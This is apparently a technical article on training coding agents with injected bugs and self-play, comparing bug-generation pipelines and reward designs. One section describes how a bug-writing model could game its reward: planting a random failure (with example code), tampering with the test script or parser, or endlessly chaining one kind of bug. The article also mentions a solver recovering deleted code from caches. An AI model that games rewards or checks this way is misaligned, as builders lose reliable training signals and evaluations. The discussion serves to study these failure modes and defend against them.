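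The injected bugs were harder for solvers to fix than real ones. Four solvers repaired between 69.6% and 97.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only 31.7% to 48.5% of the direct version's bugs and 16.8% to 37.0% of those from SWE-at-Scale+. The researchers count this as a strength, since their bugs rival tasks that experts designed to be hard. But a low solve rate can also result from an issue text that omits something the tests require, and the researchers report no check for this. The patches average about 19 changed lines, compared with 14 for the real fixes, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole gap in solve rates. The real tasks may also look easier than they are, since solvers may have seen the published fixes in training.

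The most useful result for a pipeline is that the direct version produced more varied bugs within one file than a general model asked for bugs. The researchers measured variety by *entropy*, which is 0 bits if all the bugs are of one type and 2 bits if they divide equally among four. After 200 attempts per file, the direct version reached 2.06 bits and the general model 1.22. Of the direct version's usable patches, 88% were distinct, compared with 62% for the general model. The researchers also stress that entropy rose from 0.58 bits after five attempts, but some of that rise comes from having more bugs to count, because a file with two usable bugs cannot score above 1 bit.

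All of these comparisons are limited because each starting file came from a real bug, which gave every method a realistic location that it would not have in a new repository. The work also covers only Python and discards bugs that the tests miss. Most importantly, *SWE-at-Scale* did not train a solver on the generated bugs, so it offers evidence about their form, difficulty and variety but not yet about transfer.

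### Whether realism or variety matters more

The argument for realistic bugs is that a solver learns habits suited to the bugs it trains on. If every bug is a three-line change in one function, the solver has little reason to learn to follow a fault through several files or to consider what the code should do. The main evidence comes from two separate training comparisons, in SWE-smith and *BugPilot*, where deliberately made bugs ranked last and bugs from undone pull requests or new features ranked first.

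The case for variety and volume rests on several results. Rule-based edits, which no developer would write, trained student models about as well as bugs made by undoing pull requests. Extra runs on bugs made by undoing developers' commits helped by 0.2 points more than extra runs on SWE-smith bugs, a difference of one task in 500. Spreading the same number of runs over more repositories also helped. BugPilot's highest score, 54.6%, came from combining all three collections, a total of about 9,000 runs.

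Deliberately made bugs were less natural than feature bugs, but they were also the least varied, so either difference could explain their poor results. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the two explanations by training on deliberate bugs chosen to match feature bugs in type, size and difficulty.

Until then, variety is probably the better target, because a builder can measure it and several experiments favour it. Variety doesn't require an even spread of bug types, though. Real bugs are not evenly spread, although *BugPilot* and *SWE-at-Scale* both present an even spread as a sign of quality. Even after balancing, *SWE-at-Scale*'s own collection of fixes still leaned toward logic and interface errors.

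Either effect may be small compared with that of other choices, such as which model produces the training runs. *BugPilot* also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on successful runs by GPT-5, which solved more of the bugs than Claude Sonnet 4 did. The trained model scored only 31.4%, which is 18.5 points below the 49.9% it reached after training on Claude's runs. *BugPilot* attributes this to GPT-5 writing almost no explanation of its actions. Changing the source of the extra bugs moved the score by only about 2 points.

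### Checks a builder can run

Undone pull requests from the same repositories are a good baseline because they share the code, the tests and the installed environment. A few dozen per repository are enough to show large differences. The first four checks take little effort, and a builder who also trains the injector should repeat them as the injector changes.

1. Compare the number of lines changed, leaving out new files and documentation. Use the whole distribution or the median instead of the average.
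2. Compare the share of bugs that touch more than one file. Real tasks in SWE-bench Verified average 1.2 files, so a collection averaging four is testing something else.
3. Compare how many tests fail. Where the yardstick has a bug in the same function, compute the Ochiai similarity as well. Bugs that break dozens of tests at once are usually easy to notice and may not need much debugging.
4. Have a model sort injected and real bugs into types without telling it which are which, and read a sample of its answers. Look for types that occur among real bugs and never among the injected ones.
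5. Train two copies of a model on equal numbers of runs, one from the new bugs and one from the yardstick, and test both on real bugs that neither has seen. The real bugs should come from other repositories, or from after the date of the injected version.

The last check needs more repetition than published comparisons have used. With 500 real bugs and the variation seen in BugPilot's results, about eight test runs per model would make a 2-point difference three times as large as its standard error. The builder should also repeat the training at least once, because test runs alone cannot show how much two models trained with the same recipe differ.

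## Training the bug writer together with the solver

A fixed set of injected bugs becomes less useful as training goes on. The usual reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same bug, so the solver learns nothing when all of them pass or all of them fail. If the solver repairs a bug 30% of the time, eight attempts include both a success and a failure 94% of the time. That drops to 34% once the solver repairs the bug 95% of the time, and it is 8% for a bug the solver repairs 1% of the time. A builder can sort the bugs by difficulty beforehand, but the sorting goes out of date as the solver changes.

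Some builders therefore train the injector as well, and reward it for bugs that suit the current solver. They call this *self-play*, after programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Later work on whole repositories tends to compare against Self-play SWE-RL, built by Wei and colleagues. It uses one model with 32 billion parameters as both injector and solver, with a different prompt for each role, and combines the rewards from both in training. The model gets a container image with a repository installed, and has to work out how to run the tests.

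### The five files

The injector explores the repository, breaks it, and submits five files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| bug_inject.diff | The patch that breaks the program |
| test_weaken.diff | A patch that removes or loosens tests that catch the bug |
| test_files.txt | The test files that the grader restores before each run |
| test_script.sh | The command that runs the tests |
| test_parser.py | A program that turns the printed results into a list of passes and failures |

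Weakening the tests imitates the way real bugs survive, which is that no test catches them. It also provides the solver's instructions. Suppose the injector shortens pages() to `n // size` and deletes the test with eleven items. The solver receives the broken program with the weaker tests, plus a message that somebody is improving the test suite and the code does not yet pass. The message includes the weakening patch in reverse:

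```diff
 def test_pages():
     assert pages(10, 5) == 2
+    assert pages(11, 5) == 3
```

Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write ordinary issue texts. The texts copied the test changes, made little sense, and became nearly identical to one another. The researchers blame the model's limited writing ability and a reward that didn't encourage quality or variety.

Since the solver can read the tests, it could special-case them. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future. The injector also chooses which test files count, so a repair could damage something that only the other files check. When Wang and colleagues ran the full test suites of SWE-bench projects, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches had done this. Running the whole suite at grading time would catch such damage.

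### Checking a submission

A script checks each submission by running it. The listed test files must exist in the original program and include every file the weakening patch changes. The parser must give a readable result for each test, and the original program must pass a minimum number of them. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. Some of those failing tests must pass once the weakening patch is applied.

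The minimum number of files encourages the bug writer to pad the bug with harmless edits. The file-by-file undoing described earlier, which Wei and colleagues call *inverse mutation testing*, guards against this. It starts from a change that makes tests fail and checks whether every file in it contributed to the failure.

The check can reject a pair of real bugs when one hides the other, as with the combined bugs in pages() and page_items(). If those functions were in separate files, a test that requests page 1 would keep the check from rejecting the pair, since that test fails only because of the bug in page_items().

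### Deleted code and failed repairs

Wei and colleagues tried three prompts for the injector. The simplest is only a request for bugs. The second instructs the injector to delete whole files or large pieces of code and then patch the rest so the project still runs. The third instructs it to search the project's history for fixes and improvements and undo some of them, possibly combining changes from several dates.

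Deleting code forces the solver to work out from the tests and the calling code what the deleted code did. If pages() is deleted, the solver can learn from page_items() that the function takes a length and a page size, and from the tests that it rounds up. But deletions mostly give the solver practice at writing code from scratch, while most real bugs are in existing code that is slightly wrong. The solver may also be unable to repair large deletions early in training.

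To get more varied bugs, Wei and colleagues reuse the solver's own failures. If the solver answers the `n // size` bug with `n // size + 1`, the eleven-item test passes but the ten-item test now fails. The program with this failed repair becomes a new task, called a *higher-order bug*, and the original program still defines the correct behaviour. These bugs are mistakes the solver really makes, and producing them takes no extra work. They stop after one such step, because later failures would tend to repeat existing bugs.

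Reusing the solver's failed repairs as new bugs is risky when the tests reject acceptable repairs, because the solver is then rewarded for undoing sensible code. Wei and colleagues do not test how much these higher-order bugs contribute, so the bugs' value is unknown.

### The injector's reward

Eight solver attempts give each valid bug a solve rate s, the share that succeed. The injector's reward is

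- −1 if the submission fails a check,
- −0.8 if no attempt succeeds or every attempt succeeds,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The injector's reward is 0.775 for a bug that one attempt in eight repairs and −0.125 for a bug that five in eight repair. The injector therefore does best with bugs that are hard but not impossible. Bugs with extremely low solve rates are a poor target, though, because all eight attempts will probably fail.

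The best target follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds, assuming independent attempts. On average s equals p, so the formula 1 − 1.8s averages 1 − 1.8p. It already gives the right value when every attempt succeeds, since 1 − 1.8 is −0.8. When none succeeds it gives 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too much, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^8. The expected reward is therefore

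R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8.

The slope is zero where 14.4(1 − p)^7 = 1.8, or (1 − p)^7 = 1/8, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

| True chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 35% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.09 |

Wei and colleagues estimate that the bug writer's expected reward peaks at a solve rate of around 0.2. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to train task writers, puts the peak near the middle of the range, which is too high. The penalty of 0.8 cancels out of the calculation, so changing it would not move the peak, but changing the number of solver attempts would. The peak is at 0.37 with four attempts and 0.17 with sixteen.

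### What self-play achieved

The model trained for 150 steps on 512 graphics processors, 448 of which only ran the agents. It finished 10.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than it started. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, much less than the gain on that benchmark. They also trained a copy of the model on the same repositories with issues, tests and test commands that people had written or selected. The self-play model stayed ahead of this copy on both benchmarks throughout training, even though it saw no issue texts in training and both benchmarks consist of them.

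Other teams obtained smaller gains when they reran the method on a smaller scale. In *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds and levelled off at 48.0% by the fifth. In *SWE-growth*, a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between evaluation runs. Both teams were testing rival methods, so they had less reason to optimize this one.

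Wei and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. Training only the injector made the model worse at repairing bugs. Training only the solver, on valid bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, did worse than training both. Of the three prompts for the injector, simply asking for bugs gave the weakest results, because the injector resorted to one-line edits such as changing a starting value from 0 to 1. Asking it to delete code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. This fits the finding in BugPilot and SWE-smith that bugs made on request are the least useful for training.

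The solve-rate reward, however, contributed almost nothing. When the researchers replaced it with +1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them, the model learned nearly as well. They explain that the injector can learn little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. The arithmetic supports this. At the best target solve rate, 0.26, the reward for one bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44. Moving the true solve rate to 0.35 lowers the average reward by only 0.06. The injector would need nearly a hundred bugs at each rate before that difference was as large as its standard error.

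The checks seem to matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a simpler game in which one role writes a Python function with an input and the other predicts what it prints. Removing the check that runs the proposed code made training collapse permanently under every reward the researchers tried. In Self-play SWE-RL, the injector also changes even without solve-rate feedback, because it shares its weights with the improving solver. The results support making new bugs during training but give little reason to run eight solver attempts just to reward the injector.

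Builders who want a difficulty signal can get one with less compute. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* replaces the solver's attempts with a *probe*, a small trained predictor that estimates difficulty in one pass. Injectors can learn to fool the probe, so a task that the probe rates highly but the solver fails becomes a negative example for the next probe.

### How an injector could win without teaching anything

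Self-play in Go keeps pushing players to improve, because a player wins only by playing better than its opponent. Wei and colleagues argue that bug injection lacks this property, since a capable enough injector could collect its maximum reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing useful.

The argument assumes that once a bug has passed the checks, its reward depends only on the solve rate. Wei's formula meets this condition, and its peak at a solve rate of 0.26 gives the injector a fixed target. Giving every valid bug the same reward removes that target and, according to the ablation, does little harm. But an injector could then settle on whichever kind of bug is easiest to produce.

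The injector must also be able to set the solve rate regardless of the solver's skill. One way is to plant a random failure:

```python
def pages(n, size):
    if random.random() < 0.36:
        return -1
    return (n + size - 1) // size
```

Each of the three tests in the example repository calls pages() once, so all three pass 26% of the time (0.64³). A solver that changes nothing would earn its reward at the rate the injector is trained to aim for. But the bug is easy to spot, and a solver that deletes the two extra lines will always pass. Wei and colleagues therefore imagine an injector that also scrambles the whole codebase so that no solver can find the planted lines. This takes an enormous patch, so a limit on patch size would prevent it.

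Running the broken program several times or grading the same repair twice exposes simple randomness. A cleverer bug writer could make the failure depend on the exact text of the code, so the result would stay the same on every run but vary from one repair to the next. A builder could check for this by adding a harmless comment to a repair and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The grader restores the original test files, so the injector cannot tamper with them. But the injector also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and it could make either one report failures at random. Builders can prevent this by supplying both files themselves, as Yang and colleagues did.

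An injector can also control the solve rate without cheating, by making one kind of bug harder and harder. Wei and colleagues call this *tunnel vision* and compare it to teaching multiplication with ever longer numbers. Chaining bugs together works the same way. If the solver repairs a certain kind of bug 64% of the time, it will solve a task with three independent bugs of that kind 26% of the time. To keep the solve rate near 26%, the injector needs six bugs when the solver improves to 80%, and thirteen when it reaches 90%. Checks for randomness or tampering would not detect either method.

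The claim that the solver learns nothing is strongest for random failures, where the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the repair. Under tunnel vision the solver does learn, improving from 64% to 90% on one kind of bug, but it loses out on the kinds it doesn't practise.

Wei and colleagues doubt that an injector would learn such strategies on its own during training if it doesn't understand the situation it is in. The solve-rate signal was too weak to affect their results much in 150 steps, which suggests that it was also too weak to teach elaborate cheating. Longer training or a stronger model could change that. Cursor's solver learned to recover deleted code from caches without being shown how.

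Better evidence for tunnel vision comes from self-play on reasoning problems instead of bugs. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes question writers that met a diversity requirement with questions that looked different but drew on the same few skills. It proposes remembering earlier questions, penalizing similar ones, and measuring variety by the skills the solver uses. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a 3-billion-parameter model's outputs became less varied during self-play, but stayed more varied when the researchers froze the question writer.

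Wei and colleagues suggest drawing on large and diverse collections of real code and keeping the injector close to the strategy in its original prompt. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language, because two roles that only have to understand each other can drift from how people write. These limits are sensible, but they keep the training far from the unlimited self-play that made AlphaZero strong.

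### Rewarding a bug for what it teaches

If the solve rate, s, is a poor measure of what a bug teaches, the reward could measure the teaching more directly. *CompassPlay* (2026) does this by replacing the common reward of 1 − s with one based on how a task changes the solver. Xiao and colleagues apply a related idea to repositories.

The system uses a model to summarize recurring mistakes and successful methods from records of the solver's past attempts. Each summary is a short document called a *skill*, with a name, a description, the conditions where it applies and a list of steps. The injector receives one skill and one repository and writes a repair task aimed at that skill. A task must have valid files, refer to code that exists, give the same test results on repeated runs, and have at least one working repair.

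Each valid task then earns a reward based on its *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. The reward is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the direction that would help on a fixed set of trusted tasks. It is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A random failure would push the solver in a random direction and earn about 0 on average, however well the injector tuned its solve rate.

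After three rounds, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0% for the team's rerun of Self-play SWE-RL on the same number of tasks. The skills seem to be responsible for most of the gain. Without them, but with the gradient reward still in place, the score was 46.2%, no better than the rerun. The published ablations do not test the skills without the gradient reward. The method also requires trusted tasks that resemble the work the solver will eventually do.

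### Drift toward odd bugs

Tests can show that an edit broke something, but not that a programmer would ever make that edit. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the injector is trained only on a test-based reward. Its tasks are single Python functions rather than whole repositories. The solver gets the function's description, the broken code and the test output, and writes a corrected version.

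They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles on 900 tasks, with four repair attempts per bug. The injector earned a reward of 1 if between 25% and 75% of the attempts succeeded, which means one, two or three successes out of four. Its expected reward is therefore highest at a solve rate of 50%, about twice Wei's target.

To measure drift, Choi and colleagues built *BugSourceBench*, which gives the solver the same 127 functions with bugs from four sources. For one source, people planted bugs in correct code, and for another, they edited a model's incorrect solutions. The other two sources are mistakes that a weaker model and a stronger model made while trying to solve the task.

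| Source of the bugs | No training | Solver only | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model errors edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Weaker model's errors | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Stronger model's errors | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

During ordinary self-play, the injector's bugs became harder and the solver got better at fixing them, as intended. On BugSourceBench, though, the solver improved early and then declined, most of all on the two sources that people had worked on. The selected model in the table still does better than the untrained one on every source, so in this comparison the drift erased only part of the gain. Another comparison in the same work shows ordinary self-play at only 20.9% on average, below the untrained model, which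 would make the drift much more serious. Choi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The remedy, *anchoring*, uses a reference set of 900 bugs in other functions, drawn equally from the four sources. The solver sometimes gets one of these bugs instead of a generated one. The injector gets a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more closely than its recent output did. A separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers for this comparison. Adding reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%. Together they raised it to 36.1%.

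That gain is 36 extra repairs out of 508. Of these, 27 are on the two sources of unedited model errors, and two are on the bugs that human annotators introduced on purpose rather than by accident.

The reference set matters as much as the method. It comes from the same four sources as the test, and training steers the model toward the kinds of bugs it contains. With only human-made references, the model scored 67.5% on bugs planted by people, its best result, but only about 11% to 12% on model errors. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 bugs, anchoring beat ordinary self-play by 1.6 points, 60.3% to 58.7%. When Choi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, the lead rose to 7.6 points. Anchoring therefore works best for someone who has examples of the bugs the solver will face, though as few as 50 examples helped.

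Restricting the injector to a fixed list of small edits did not prevent the problem. That version averaged 23.4% across the four sources, less than the untrained model.

### When the solver fails every attempt

Anchoring does not help if the generated bugs are too hard for the solver, as they often are on repositories. In SWE-growth, only 13 of 63 groups of attempts contained both a success and a failure. Those 13 came from a few of the source issues, although SWE-growth drew equally on four programming languages.

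The team gave the 47 bugs that the solver had failed completely to a stronger model, the *teacher*, which does not change during training. It repaired 17 of them at least once in four attempts and 9 at least twice. Training then has two stages:

1. When the solver fails every attempt and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns by imitating the teacher's successful runs.
2. The solver tries again. If its results are now mixed and its solve rate is still below the teacher's, the bug goes into reinforcement learning.

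The injector earns 1 for a bug that qualifies for either stage, 0 for a valid bug that qualifies for neither, −0.4 for an invalid patch, and −1 for a change that stops the program from running. In a small trial of the first stage, the solver had failed every attempt at five bugs. After twelve training steps, it fixed three of them in some attempts but not in others.

| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
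|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher's examples | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Imitating a teacher on about 6,800 existing tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the full method leads plain imitation by 0.9 points, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. It leads clearly on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks that none of the training covered. The full method started from only 101 real issues. Part of its gain comes from first imitating another strong model, Kimi K3. Without that step, it reached 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. A stronger teacher did not always help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 51.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 38.5% for the standard teacher, but the solver that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished at 31.1%.

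The effect of training the injector is less clear. The solver repaired 8.7% of a frozen injector's bugs on all four attempts and 24.0% of a trained injector's, so the trained injector's bugs were often easier. These percentages are consistent with samples of 23 and 25 bugs. The number of bugs that the solver repaired on some attempts but not others fell from 10 with the frozen injector to 9 with the trained one. The teacher outperformed the solver on 6 of those 10 bugs and on all 9 of the trained injector's. The reward favours bugs on which the teacher does better, but with samples this small, chance could explain the difference.

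### Hard bugs and faulty tasks

Neither model repaired the remaining 30 bugs. A repair exists for each, because the original program passes the tests, but some bugs may be unfair, with a misleading issue text or tests that require behaviour nobody could infer. Wei's reward gives the injector −0.8 whether an unrepaired bug is fair or not. The teacher helps to separate hard bugs from faulty ones, but a single success is weak evidence that a bug is fair, because wrong repairs sometimes pass the tests. If all 47 bugs were beyond the teacher and a tenth of its wrong repairs passed, about 16 bugs would show at least one success, close to the 17 observed. Only two or three would show two successes, compared with the 9 observed. Requiring two successes is a useful filter, unless the same wrong repair passes repeatedly.

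Four failures are also weak evidence that a bug is impossible, since a solver with a true solve rate as high as 53% could plausibly fail four times in a row. When a later SWE-growth test with fixed models doubled the attempts from four to eight, the share of bugs that the solver always failed fell only from 34.9% to 32.1%, so most of these failures were not due to chance.

A builder can investigate the rest by giving the solver a little more help each time:

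| Step | Likely problem if the outcome changes |
|---|---|
| Undo the bug and grade the original several times | An unstable test or environment, if any run fails |
| Show the solver the failing tests | The issue text left something out |
| Name the function that the bug changed | The fault is hard to find |
| Allow more attempts, or try a stronger model | The bug is hard but fair |

The second step needs care because a failing test also makes fair bugs easier. Reading the failed repairs helps to show whether a bug is fair. If several repairs behave the same way and match the documentation but fail a test, the test is probably wrong, and the builder should drop or rewrite the task. Bugs that are hard but fair are worth keeping for a later version of the solver.
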